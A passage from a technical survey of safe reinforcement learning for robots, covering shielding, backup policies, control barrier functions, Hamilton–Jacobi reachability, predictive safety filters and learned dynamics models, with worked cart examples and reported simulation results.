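An engineer can write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A program combines them with a simplified model of the tank and assumes that inflow and consumption always take the worst possible values. It then works backwards to remove every unviable state. Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The resulting *shield* allows only actions that keep the system within the remaining states.

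In the example, the shield lets the controller open the valve only at 14 litres or below, because the level can rise by 6 litres before the valve may close again. The controller may close the valve only at 3 litres or above. A rule that checked only the next step would let the controller open the valve at 18 litres, and the tank could overflow two steps later.

The guarantee holds only if the simplified model is correct. If the inflow sometimes reaches 3 litres per step, opening the valve at 14 litres can make the tank overflow despite the shield. The model must also be small enough for the program to search. A seven-joint arm has 10¹⁴ states even if the position and speed of each joint are each divided into only ten intervals.

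### A safe region for walking robots

A legged robot that has lost its balance usually needs more than one corrected action to recover. Yang and colleagues (2022) therefore let a backup policy control a walking robot until it is stable again. Their criterion for switching between the learning policy and the backup policy is only partly a heuristic, because it also relies on a model of the robot's movements.

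A simpler criterion appears in work by Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*. They define a safe region around the robot's upright posture. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, the distance from this posture is

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

where z is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. When D exceeds a set radius, a previously trained backup policy takes over and tries to bring the robot upright. The radius starts small and grows during training, so the task policy gradually gets more freedom.

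Proximal policy optimisation assumes that the network being trained chose the actions, so the backup policy's actions would distort the task policy's training. SafeExplorer therefore excludes the backup policy's steps from the ordinary update. It also trains the task policy to imitate the backup policy, but only on successful rescues.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on the Go1 and on two standard simulated figures, HalfCheetah, which runs in a vertical plane, and the four-legged Ant. All the tests took place in simulation. The table gives average falls over ten training runs:

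| Simulated robot | Falls without a backup policy | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the backup policy | Reduction, leaving out backup training | Reduction, counting backup training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer measure for anyone who doesn't already have a backup policy. The reductions are larger if several training runs share one backup policy. With forty runs, they are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. The researchers also suggest training the backup policy in simulation or in a rig, where falls do little harm.

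An algorithm that treated falls as a constraint and used no backup policy fell 838 times on Ant. SafeExplorer fell about as often, but its total was far higher when falls during its backup training were included. The constraint-based algorithm earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward, however, and on the Go1 it fell more than 37,000 times, so constraints alone were not a reliable substitute for a backup policy.

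A fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, shows how much the rule's details matter. The first version of the rule measured the robot's distance from the upright posture in the same way, by adding the squares of a height in metres and an angle in radians. When the walker's legs gave way but its body stayed upright, this distance never exceeded about 0.55. The radius of the safe region grew beyond that during training, so the check could no longer detect these falls. With this version, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the check never triggered. Even with a good backup policy, the walker fell 33,000 to 35,000 times, compared with 38,000 without one.

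The researchers then rescaled height and tilt so that both kinds of fall reached a distance of 1 at failure. With a small safe region, falls dropped to 9,634, but the backup policy controlled 27% of the steps late in training and the reward was 25% lower than without it.

The quality of the backup policy mattered just as much. To measure it, Daneshmand and colleagues placed the walker in 200 states from which it would almost always have fallen without help, and counted how often the backup policy brought it back to the safe region. They call this share the catch rate. They then trained the walker with three different backup policies and the same rule:

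| Backup policy's catch rate | Falls in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No backup policy | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A backup policy that saved the walker in 72% of these states led to three times as many falls as having none. With either of the weaker policies, the walker never learned to walk. It fell about every 70 steps throughout training, compared with every 210 steps when it learned without a backup policy. For this walker and this rule, a backup policy is harmful if its success rate is below a threshold somewhere between 72% and 97%. The threshold may be different for other robots.

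Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training on the task. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot, testing the policy with the 72% catch rate in 200 such states would cause about 56 falls.

### Design effort and unlisted hazards

A heuristic is hard to improve on when the hazard is easy to name and measure. An engineer knows a joint's limits from the manufacturer's data, so there is little reason to collect data by exceeding them. Pham and colleagues generated the corresponding constraints automatically from the robot's description file.

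Designing these heuristics quickly becomes more work when they must account for the robot's surroundings. For the collision constraints, Pham and colleagues had to build a simplified shape by hand for every part of the arm and list the pairs of objects to monitor, such as the gripper and the forearm or the elbow and the obstacle. Daneshmand and colleagues needed a separate distance formula, radius and backup policy for each robot. The failure on Walker2D came from a formula that looked reasonable, and it took thousands of simulated falls to reveal the mistake, which an engineer working with a real robot would want to find much sooner.

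A rule also covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. If a colleague leaves an unmonitored glass on the table, the distance rule lets the arm hit it at full speed while every constraint in the quadratic program is satisfied. Pham and colleagues point out that the constraint works only if the camera locates the object correctly, so a listed object can be missed too. Lowering the risk threshold does not help in either case, since the rule calculates no risk for an object it doesn't include. García and Fernández's distance from known states is less prone to this problem, because an unfamiliar situation triggers it even if nobody has named the hazard. But it also misses the glass if the glass doesn't change any measurement in the state.

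## Dynamics models written from physics

The cart's stopping distance comes from its equations of motion. If the cart accelerates at a for a step of length t, its distance d from the wall and its speed v become

d′ = d − v·t − ½·a·t²

v′ = v + a·t

These two lines are a dynamics model. An engineer can write them down before the cart ever moves, so the model needs no crash data. But it predicts only one step. If the cart accelerates when it is at 1.25 m, it hits the wall 0.7 s later, and the check has to consider everything the cart could do in that time. Control engineers have three established methods for this. They can express the check as a formula, calculate its result in advance for every state, or plan a way to safety at each step.

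### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to every state. The states where h is zero or positive form the safe set, which the robot must not leave. The cart needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v when it brakes fully at b, so h can be the distance it has to spare:

h = d − v²/(2b)

With b = 2 m/s², h is 0.25 m in the starting state. To keep it from becoming negative, the check limits how fast it may fall. The distance to the wall shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance grows at the rate v·a/b, so the rate of change of h is

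ḣ = −v − v·a/b

The check allows only actions that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −c·h

where c is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, and at zero h may not fall at all. For the cart at 1.25 m, the condition gives these results with two values of c:

| Action | ḣ | Allowed with c = 10 per second (ḣ ≥ −2.5 m/s) | Allowed with c = 5 per second (ḣ ≥ −1.25 m/s) | h after the step |
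|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −4 m/s | No | No | −0.17 m |
| Coast | −2 m/s | Yes | No | 0.05 m |
| Brake | 0 m/s | Yes | Yes | 0.25 m |

A smaller c makes the check intervene earlier but more gently. If the cart can choose any acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s², the condition becomes a ≤ b·(c·h/v − 1). With c = 5, the check replaces the proposed acceleration with light braking at 0.75 m/s², which leaves h at 0.13 m. For a robot with several motors, the computer solves a quadratic program like the one in OptLayer. The program can be solved quickly because ḣ depends linearly on the motor commands in many robots' equations.

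The choice of h matters more than the choice of c. If h is the distance alone, h = d, its rate of change is −v. This doesn't include the acceleration, so no action can change it immediately. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) points out that such a function is therefore not a control barrier function. The speed limit that Pham and colleagues used has the same form as the condition above, with h as the distance beyond the security distance. It would work if the arm could change its speed instantly, but a real arm can't, so the limit fails in the cases described earlier.

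A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 and satisfies the condition at every moment is guaranteed never to leave the safe set. But a cart that chooses its acceleration only every tenth of a second can violate the condition between decisions. With c = 10, the formula permits an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², but by the end of the step h has fallen to −3 mm, and the cart will touch the wall at about 0.1 m/s. Engineers can avoid this with a smaller c or a version of the condition for discrete steps.

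*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping, accounting for the limits of the brakes and steering. An engineer can find a suitable h by hand for both problems. This is difficult for more complex robots, because every state in the safe set must have at least one action that satisfies the condition within the motors' limits. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, who helped develop these methods, describes how to find h in general as an open research question.

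### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The second method, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, calculates the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to find it. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid a failure and the disturbance, which may represent wind or another vehicle, tries to cause one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation treats the first aircraft as the controller and the second as the disturbance, and assumes that the second flies in whatever way is worst for the first.

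The analysis also lets the disturbance respond instantly to each of the controller's actions. Real wind does not respond to a pilot, but the guarantee has to cover every wind that could blow, including the worst one for the action the pilot has chosen.

The *value function* V gives, for every starting state, the smallest distance from failure that occurs within the horizon if both players in this game play perfectly. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure, so the state is unviable. For the cart without any disturbance, the best play is to brake fully, and V is the same as h. If a slope of unknown steepness can push the cart towards the wall at up to 0.2 m/s², only 1.8 m/s² of braking remains in the worst case. V after coasting is then −0.06 m instead of 0.05 m, so the check rejects coasting.

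For most systems nobody can write V as a formula, so a computer calculates it on a grid of states. It first stores the current distance from failure, ℓ(s), at each grid point. It then works backwards in time, one step per sweep:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min( ℓ(s), maxₐ min_w Vₖ(s′) )

Here s′ is the state that follows from action a and disturbance w. After k sweeps, the value at each point covers the next k steps. In the state that the cart reaches by accelerating, the value starts at 1.04 m. It falls to 0.08 m after six sweeps and to −0.01 m after seven, and it settles at −0.17 m after eleven. (The calculation lets the cart continue through the wall, so that a negative value shows how far it would have overshot.)

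Once the computer has finished the grid, it checks each proposed action by predicting the next state and looking up that state's value. If the value is positive, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the action that leads to the highest value. The grid therefore also supplies the best possible backup policy, so the check cannot approve an action by relying on brakes or skills that the backup policy lacks. The check also intervenes as little as possible for the assumed disturbance, because it rejects only states from which even this policy could not have saved the robot.

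This guarantee holds for the exact solution, but a grid only approximates it. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compared their program with an established one on a pursuit between two vehicles. The unviable region was about 7% smaller in their program because the two programs handled the edges of the grid and the numerical smoothing differently. When they matched these settings, the difference shrank to 0.6% or less. Engineers can allow for such errors by intervening when V falls below a small positive number instead of zero.

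### Why the grid stops at about four variables

With 51 grid points for each variable, the cart's distance and speed require 51², or 2,601, points. Each further variable multiplies this number by 51. The last column of the table combines two solving times that Weekly and Bayen measured on a workstation graphics card with an extrapolation at the same time per point as in their four-variable case:

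| System | State variables | Grid points | Time for one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, described by relative position and heading | 3 | 132,651 | 0.009 s |
| Pursuit between two vehicles | 4 | 6.8 million | 0.22 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 320,000 years |
| Arm with seven joints (position and speed of each) | 14 | 8 × 10²³ | about 840 million years |

The extrapolation is optimistic, because each added variable also increases the work per point, and no computer could store the last two grids. A coarser grid doesn't help much. Even with ten points per variable, the arm has 10¹⁴ states, the same number that ruled out a shield, and its moving obstacles would add more variables.

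Alla, Dower and Liu put the usual limit of grid methods at four state variables on standard computers in *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022). Faster hardware has not raised that limit since. Weekly and Bayen write that their program improves only the constant factors, not the exponential growth with the number of state variables.

The improvement still matters for small systems. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours calculating a grid before a mission and could not update it if the wind or the obstacles changed. Weekly and Bayen's program can recalculate the three-variable case 112 times per second on the workstation, and 66 times per second with a slightly coarser grid on a small computer made for robots. The four-variable case takes 0.22 s with 51 points per variable, which is too slow for a robot that decides every tenth of a second. With 31 points it takes 0.016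 s, but the boundary of the safe set is less precise.

### Predictive safety filters

A robot only needs to know whether it can still reach safety from the state it is about to enter, not the value of every possible state. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that uses the model to check this at each step, accepting an action only if the computer can find a plan for continuing safely afterwards.

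The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the limits on states and actions, a horizon of N steps and a *terminal safe set*. This is a set of states from which a simple controller is known to keep the robot within its limits forever. For the cart, it could consist of all states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. The computer searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in the terminal safe set. Among all such sequences, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the task policy's proposal.
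2. If it finds one, the robot executes only the first action. This is the proposed action itself if a safe plan can begin with it.
3. If it finds none, it searches again with a horizon one step shorter, and continues to shorten the horizon by a step each time the full search fails.
4. When the horizon reaches zero, the robot is in the terminal safe set and the simple controller takes over.

The third step always succeeds if the model is correct. The robot has executed the first of the previous plan's N actions and is now exactly where the plan predicted, so the remaining N − 1 actions still lead to the terminal safe set. A robot that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one. It rarely has to follow a plan to the end, because a new one usually replaces it at the next step, and the cart can keep moving without ever visiting the terminal set.

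If the proposed action for the cart at 1.25 m is to accelerate at 2 m/s², no plan can begin with it, so the filter reduces the acceleration to just under 0.5 m/s². The filter needs a horizon of at least 12 steps because the cart takes slightly more than a second to stop afterwards. With a horizon of eight steps, it would find no plan for a cart moving at 2 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall. A short horizon therefore causes false alarms here, whereas it caused missed hazards in the simpler checks described earlier because they did not require the prediction to end in a safe state.

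Real equations are never exact, so the filter has to leave a margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, an early version of the same paper, reduce the permitted range at step i of the plan by the fraction

εᵢ = ε·(1 + √ρ + √ρ² + … + √ρⁱ⁻¹)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller can bring the robot back to its planned path. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, for example, the plan may use only 81% of the permitted range by step 20. For any such margin, there is provably a model error small enough for the filter to work. If a plan exists at the start and the error stays below that size with a given probability, the robot stays within its limits at all times with at least that probability.

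The researchers tested the filter on two simulated systems. In the first, a motor had to swing a hanging pendulum up to the vertical without overshooting. The filter's initial model was based on only ten measurements near the hanging position. The filter planned only through states where the model's uncertainty was low enough, which at first made the movements cautious. After 120 attempts, the researchers had collected 18,000 measurements, and with a model refined on these, the filter allowed a complete swing-up.

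In the second, harder test, a simulated quadrotor started at 3.5 m and had to learn to approach a point 20 cm above the ground quickly, without descending below 17.5 cm or exceeding a vertical speed of 1 m/s. The researchers first built a model from 100 random manoeuvres at a safe altitude. The terminal safe set was all altitudes above 1.5 m. The drone touched the ground many times in 240 attempts without the filter, but stayed within its limits in all 240 attempts with it. By the end, the filter no longer had to intervene, because the learning algorithm was penalised heavily each time it did.

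The task policy in this test was a simple controller with four adjustable numbers, so its behaviour varied much less than that of a neural network with random weights. The filter's guarantee doesn't depend on where the proposals come from, but the test shows little about how often the filter would interfere with such a network. The required probabilities were also modest, at 95% for the pendulum and 90% for the drone.

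### The same pendulum with each method

Wabersich and Taylor's tutorial compares the three methods on a simulated pendulum that balances upright on a motor. The pendulum may lean at most 0.3 radians (17°) and turn at most 0.6 radians per second. The motor can hold it only up to about 9°, so a pendulum at rest at 12° is within the limits but certain to fall beyond them. The proposed action alternated between full torque in each direction for six seconds.

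All three methods kept the pendulum within its limits. The barrier function corrected the actions gradually, with jumps only where the proposed action jumped. But it had the smallest safe set, because the researchers had to choose a formula by hand and a simple one doesn't fit the true boundary. The Hamilton–Jacobi grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute to compute on a laptop and gave a much larger set. But its corrections were abrupt, since the check does nothing until the pendulum reaches the boundary and then takes over completely. The predictive filter with a 20-step horizon made smooth corrections and had a large safe set, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. With a horizon of only two steps, it interfered more than any other method.

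The researchers also calculated what a filter would do if it had all future proposals in advance. This filter overrode the task policy for the first 1.8 seconds and then accepted every action. A real filter can't do this, because it receives one proposal at a time. Making the smallest change at each step therefore doesn't produce the smallest change over the run.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these guarantees depend on the equations being accurate. Suppose the cart has coasted and has 5 cm to spare, but its brakes take 0.05 s to engage, a delay that the model leaves out. The cart travels 10 cm in that time and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, even though h and V were both positive and the computer had found a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Once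 the real state differs from the predicted one, the rest of the old plan may no longer be valid, and there may be no new one. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second calculation that permits small violations and steers the robot back to states from which the filter can plan again, but the robot may already have collided with something by then.

A margin for disturbances helps only if the engineer chooses its size well. If the assumed push towards the wall is 0.2 m/s² and the real one is 0.5 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. If the engineer assumes 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s in the worst case, so its starting state at 1.25 m counts as unviable. Measurements can narrow the range assumed for wind or friction, and correcting the equations with data can reduce their error. When a person may walk in any direction, it is harder to choose a margin that covers their movements without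 ruling out most actions.

The computer also needs a measurement of the state. The tutorial explicitly assumes that this measurement is direct, and Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig note in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* that most existing approaches do the same. If the cart moves at 2 m/s but its sensor reads 1.9 m/s, the calculated stopping distance is 10 cm too short, again more than the 5 cm left after coasting. Brunke and colleagues propose a filter that accounts for noisy measurements.

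Like safety heuristics, physical models leave out the robot's surroundings, because their equations describe only how the robot moves. If the cameras miss a glass on the table, the safe set includes states in which the arm's elbow hits the glass, even if the physics is exact.

### Simplified models for larger robots

Engineers can divide a large system into parts with few variables and calculate a grid for each, if the system's structure allows it. Bansal and colleagues describe several such decompositions. A neural network can also approximate the value function for many variables, but its values are harder to prove correct.

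The most common solution is to check actions with a simpler model than the full model of the robot. Wabersich and Zeilinger's quadrotor had 12 state variables, but a fast inner controller handled the motors, so their filter could plan with only ten. This simplification made planning possible, but it is valid only near hovering, which is one reason they limited the drone's speed to 1 m/s.

To keep a guarantee, the engineer must know how far the real robot can deviate from the simple model. FaSTrack, a method that Weekly and Bayen recommend for systems with more than four variables, calculates this distance in advance and enlarges every obstacle by it. If the real cart always stays within 4 cm of the simplified one, the engineer subtracts 4 cm from h. Coasting then leaves 1 cm and is still allowed. If the deviation can reach 6 cm, the check must reject coasting.

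Such methods have worked on real machines for years. The tutorial describes a racing drone with a barrier function that kept it inside a permitted area while a person flew it at 100 km/h. All the computing took place on board. A lorry with an automated driving system kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead although its model left out the brakes' complicated behaviour, because its barrier function included a margin for that error. In an industrial kitchen, a robot arm used barrier functions to adjust its movements to people nearby, since recalculating the whole movement would have taken too long. In these examples, the proposed actions came from people, planners or conventional controllers, not an untrained network.

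More recent work applies the idea to humanoid robots, which have too many variables for a grid. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained a humanoid to climb stairs. During training, a filter based on a barrier function corrected the policy's actions, and the policy earned a reward for safe behaviour. The researchers then removed the filter, and the robot continued to behave safely. They argue that a policy that always relies on a filter may never learn the constraint itself, and that solving an optimisation problem at every step can take a lot of computation. But the mathematical guarantee applies only while something enforces the barrier condition. Without the filter, safety depends on how well the network has learned to satisfy that condition, including on stairs unlike those in training. *FAITH* (2026) also combines reinforcement learning with a safety filter for systems with many variables, and its experiments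 include humanoids and real hardware.

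## Dynamics models learned from data

If the equations are slightly wrong, a robot can measure how it moves and correct them. Suppose the cart's brakes manage only 1.6 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in its model. Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 1.25 m, which is the cart's starting distance from the wall, so it has to brake fully at once. Under a check that uses the old model, the cart can coast for one step, but it then hits the wall at 0.8 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on.

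A few test stops would reveal the weak brakes. But if the cart has only driven slowly, its data contain no stops from 2 m/s, and the model has to extrapolate. All learned models are least reliable in states the robot has not visited, where a warning matters most.

### Correcting known equations

One way to limit the problem is to keep the equations and learn only their error. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is at each point. For the cart, the unknown function could be g(v), the amount by which the brakes fall short of 2 m/s² at speed v. The engineer first chooses a kernel, which describes how similar the function's values are likely to be at two speeds:

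k(v, v′) = s²·exp(−(v − v′)²/2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of the error and ℓ is the difference in speed over which it stays similar. After measuring errors y at the speeds V, the computer calculates an estimate μ and a variance σ² for any other speed:

μ(v) = k(v, V)·[K + σₙ²I]⁻¹·y

σ²(v) = k(v, v) − k(v, V)·[K + σₙ²I]⁻¹·k(V, v)

K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of measured speeds, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the assumptions are right, the true value at a given speed lies within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95% of the time.

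Suppose the cart has made one exact measurement, at 1 m/s, and found that its brakes manage 1.6 m/s². With s = 0.3 m/s² and ℓ = 0.5 m/s, the estimates are:

| Speed | Estimated braking | Error band (two standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.60 m/s² | 1.60 m/s² |
| 1.1 m/s | 1.61 m/s² | 1.49 to 1.73 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.95 m/s² | 1.35 to 2.54 m/s² |

At 2 m/s the estimate has almost returned to the old, wrong value, but the band is wide enough to include the true one. Assuming the weakest braking in the band, the cart needs 1.48 m to stop, so a check based on that assumption rejects coasting. As the cart takes measurements at gradually higher speeds, the band narrows and the check can allow more actions.

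Several groups combined such bands with the methods in the previous section. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), Fisac and colleagues used the band as the range of disturbances in a reachability calculation. Their system also compared new measurements with the model, and intervened earlier when the measurements did not fit. A real quadrotor learned a flight controller with this system without crashing, and retreated when the researchers exposed it to a strong disturbance.

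*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng et al., 2019) includes the error band in a barrier function. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller et al., 2018) uses the error band for planning. Its method predicts a region of possible states for each step of a plan instead of a single state, and the whole region has to meet the conditions of a predictive safety filter.

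A robot can also use the error bands to decide where to explore. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) starts with a small region in which a known controller is stable. It classifies a state as safe if a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy that must keep falling as the system settles, falls for every motion within the error band. The robot takes measurements at safe states where the band is wide, and as the band narrows, more states qualify as safe. In simulation, this method improved a pendulum's controller without the pendulum ever falling over.

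But the bands are reliable only if the kernel is well chosen. If the engineer had set s to 0.1 instead of 0.3, the band at 2 m/s would run from 1.75 to 2.14 m/s² and exclude the true value. The check would then miss hazards while appearing to have a margin. Eisele and colleagues note that methods for safety during training, including those of Fisac and Berkenkamp, typically rely on strong assumptions such as known or stable dynamics and an existing safe controller. The standard calculation also becomes slow with large datasets, because ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much computation.

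### Learning the whole model

Neural networks can learn from much more data and don't need equations to start with. Dalal and colleagues (2018) kept the learning problem small in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Their network does not predict the whole next state, only how the action will change a safety measurement c that must stay below a limit C:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

The network outputs g(s), which contains one number for each part of the action a. If only one constraint is about to be broken, a short formula gives the nearest permitted action:

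a* = a − λ·g(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

For example, suppose c is 0.9, the limit is 1, and g = (0.1, 0.2). The proposed action (1, 1) would raise c to 1.2. The formula gives λ = 4 and changes the action to (0.6, 0.2), which raises c to exactly 1. The correction takes almost no time because it doesn't require a solver.

But the model predicts only one step ahead, so a check based on the cart's distance from the wall would intervene too late, as it would with barrier functions. The distance to spare would work, but calculating it requires knowing in advance how strong the brakes are. The network also has to learn g from random actions that no check has filtered. Eisele and colleagues list this method among those that need either such unfiltered data or an accurate simulator.

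To warn earlier, a model must predict several steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next, so errors accumulate. If the model overestimates the cart's braking by 0.4 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 2 mm after one step and by 20 cm after ten.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) therefore uses short rollouts. It assumes that once the system enters an unviable state, a failure follows within H steps. A model that predicts at least H steps ahead can then reveal every unviable state, so the engineer doesn't have to list them. For the cart, ten steps would be enough.

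Their method does not check actions during operation. It trains the task policy on predicted failures, so that the policy learns to avoid them before they happen. For this to work, the penalty must be large enough that no reward earned before a failure can compensate for it. Thomas and colleagues treat a failed robot as if it stayed in the failure state forever and received a reward of −C at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, it is enough that

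C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The formula compares the best case for an unsafe action, a reward of r_max for H steps and then −C forever, with the worst case for a safe one, r_min forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.11 per step. If failures could take 100 steps to appear, C would have to exceed 1.73, because the discount makes a late failure count for less.

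The algorithm first collects data with random actions and trains several networks on this data. After each real episode, it retrains the networks and uses them to predict ten-step rollouts from states the robot has already visited. It then trains the policy on a mixture of 90% predicted and 10% real steps.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and a humanoid. In most cases, failure meant falling over. Compared with four methods that learned about safety without a dynamics model, their algorithm achieved similar or better rewards with far fewer failures. Raising C reduced failures further but slowed learning. They counted failures over whole training runs, which doesn't show how many harmless actions the policy learned to avoid.

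The researchers also proved that the policy takes only safe actions under certain conditions. The model must output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the algorithm must plan for the worst of them. In practice, they averaged over the networks' predictions because planning for the worst made the robot too cautious to explore, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. The robot also started with random actions, which had no protection.

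### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model lacks data. Even with unlimited data, the model couldn't predict whether the track will be wet on the cart's next run. If the cart has never braked from 2 m/s, the model's prediction of its stopping distance from that speed is also uncertain, but a few stops would provide the missing data.

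A check should respond differently to randomness than to a lack of data. Designers can compare a 2% risk caused by randomness with their threshold, but a predicted risk of 2% means very little if the model has no relevant data.

Researchers often separate the two with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, with a mean μₑ and a variance σₑ². The variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

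total variance = average of the σₑ² + variance of the μₑ

The first term describes randomness, which all the networks should have learned from the data, and the second describes how much their mean predictions differ. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to fit the same measurements, so their means are close together. Their predictions usually spread out where there are too few measurements to constrain them.

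The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction. If all the training data come from a dry track and somebody later spills oil on it, every network may predict the same short stopping distance, because the oil doesn't appear in any of the inputs.

Optimisation can make a model's errors more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a model wrongly predicts a clear path through a table, a policy trained in the model may learn to take that path because it looks shorter. A few such errors can affect many real actions.

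### Treating ignorance as a failure

Dyna-SAuR, the method that Eisele and colleagues published in 2026, deals with ignorance by treating it like a failure. The check learns to keep the robot away from both dangerous states and those in which the model is uncertain. As the robot collects data, the region in which the model is certain should grow and the check should become less strict. Each round has six steps:

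1. Seven networks learn the robot's dynamics from all the data collected so far.
2. The computer uses their disagreement to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the next state comes from ignorance. All combinations of states and actions below a threshold form the certain region.
3. A separate network, the *filter policy*, learns to restrict the robot's actions. This happens entirely inside the model. The network earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the simulated robot stays safe and within the certain region. If the robot fails or leaves this region, the network receives −100 and the rollout ends.
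4. The computer tests the filter in further rollouts, and continues training it until the rollouts no longer get longer.
5. The task policy trains with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. It loses reward whenever the filter changes its action, in proportion to the size of the change.
6. The computer adds the new measurements to the data, and the next round begins. Both policies start again from random weights.

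The filter policy sets a boundary in the space of possible actions. Actions on one side are permitted, and the system replaces any others with the nearest permitted action. Suppose a cart's only action is a force between −1 (full force to the left) and 1 (full force to the right). If the filter policy outputs 0.1, the cart may use any force above −0.8, and if it outputs 0.9, only forces above 0.8. Negative outputs set an upper limit on the force in the same way. Training discourages large outputs so that the filter doesn't forbid more than necessary. When the researchers removed this incentive, the filter still worked, but the robot performed worse.

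The filter's value function Q also has a practical meaning. With γ = 0.99 it lies between −100 and 100, and it gives a lower limit for the expected number of steps until the robot fails or leaves the certain region:

E[T] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q·(1 − γ))/2)

A value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a value of 90 to at least 298. These minimums hold for the exact value function inside the model, so they can be too high if the model is wrong or the estimate of Q is inaccurate.

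Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, with ten training runs each. In CartPole, a cart has to reach a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward without falling or jumping too high. If the robot leaves the ground too fast, no action can keep it below the height limit, so the filter has to intervene before the jump.

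| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Action variables | 1 | 6 |
| Failure | Cart leaves the track or pole tilts more than 24° | Height outside 0.8 to 1.2, or body tilts more than 52° |
| Steps of initial data | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failures after that | At most one per run | At least a hundred times fewer than with the other methods |
| Reward compared with the other safe methods | Highest | About the same as the best |

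The researchers compared Dyna-SAuR with three methods. PPO-Lagrangian constrains the expected total of failures, DH-RL learns a similar filter by interacting directly with a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna learns a dynamics model but has no protection against failures. On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than these methods. Infoprop-Dyna earned the highest reward in both tests, so Dyna-SAuR was safer but performed somewhat worse.

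These failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection. Eisele and colleagues collected that data with controllers that could already keep the system upright, but they disturbed the actions and replaced every second one with a random action. No safety check was active. They gave PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL the same number of steps before they began counting, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. But someone who wants to train a real robot also has to deal with the failures in those first steps. For Walker, the initial data are equivalent to a hundred rounds of later training, each with 40,000 real steps. The model needs this much data because it must be reliable for many combinations of six motor commands in each state.

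On CartPole, the region of certainty expanded as intended, and the cart gradually learned to reach a goal far outside the initial data. On Walker, the robot learned a gait that was absent from the initial data, but the region grew less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is still limited in how efficiently it can expand the region in systems with many variables.

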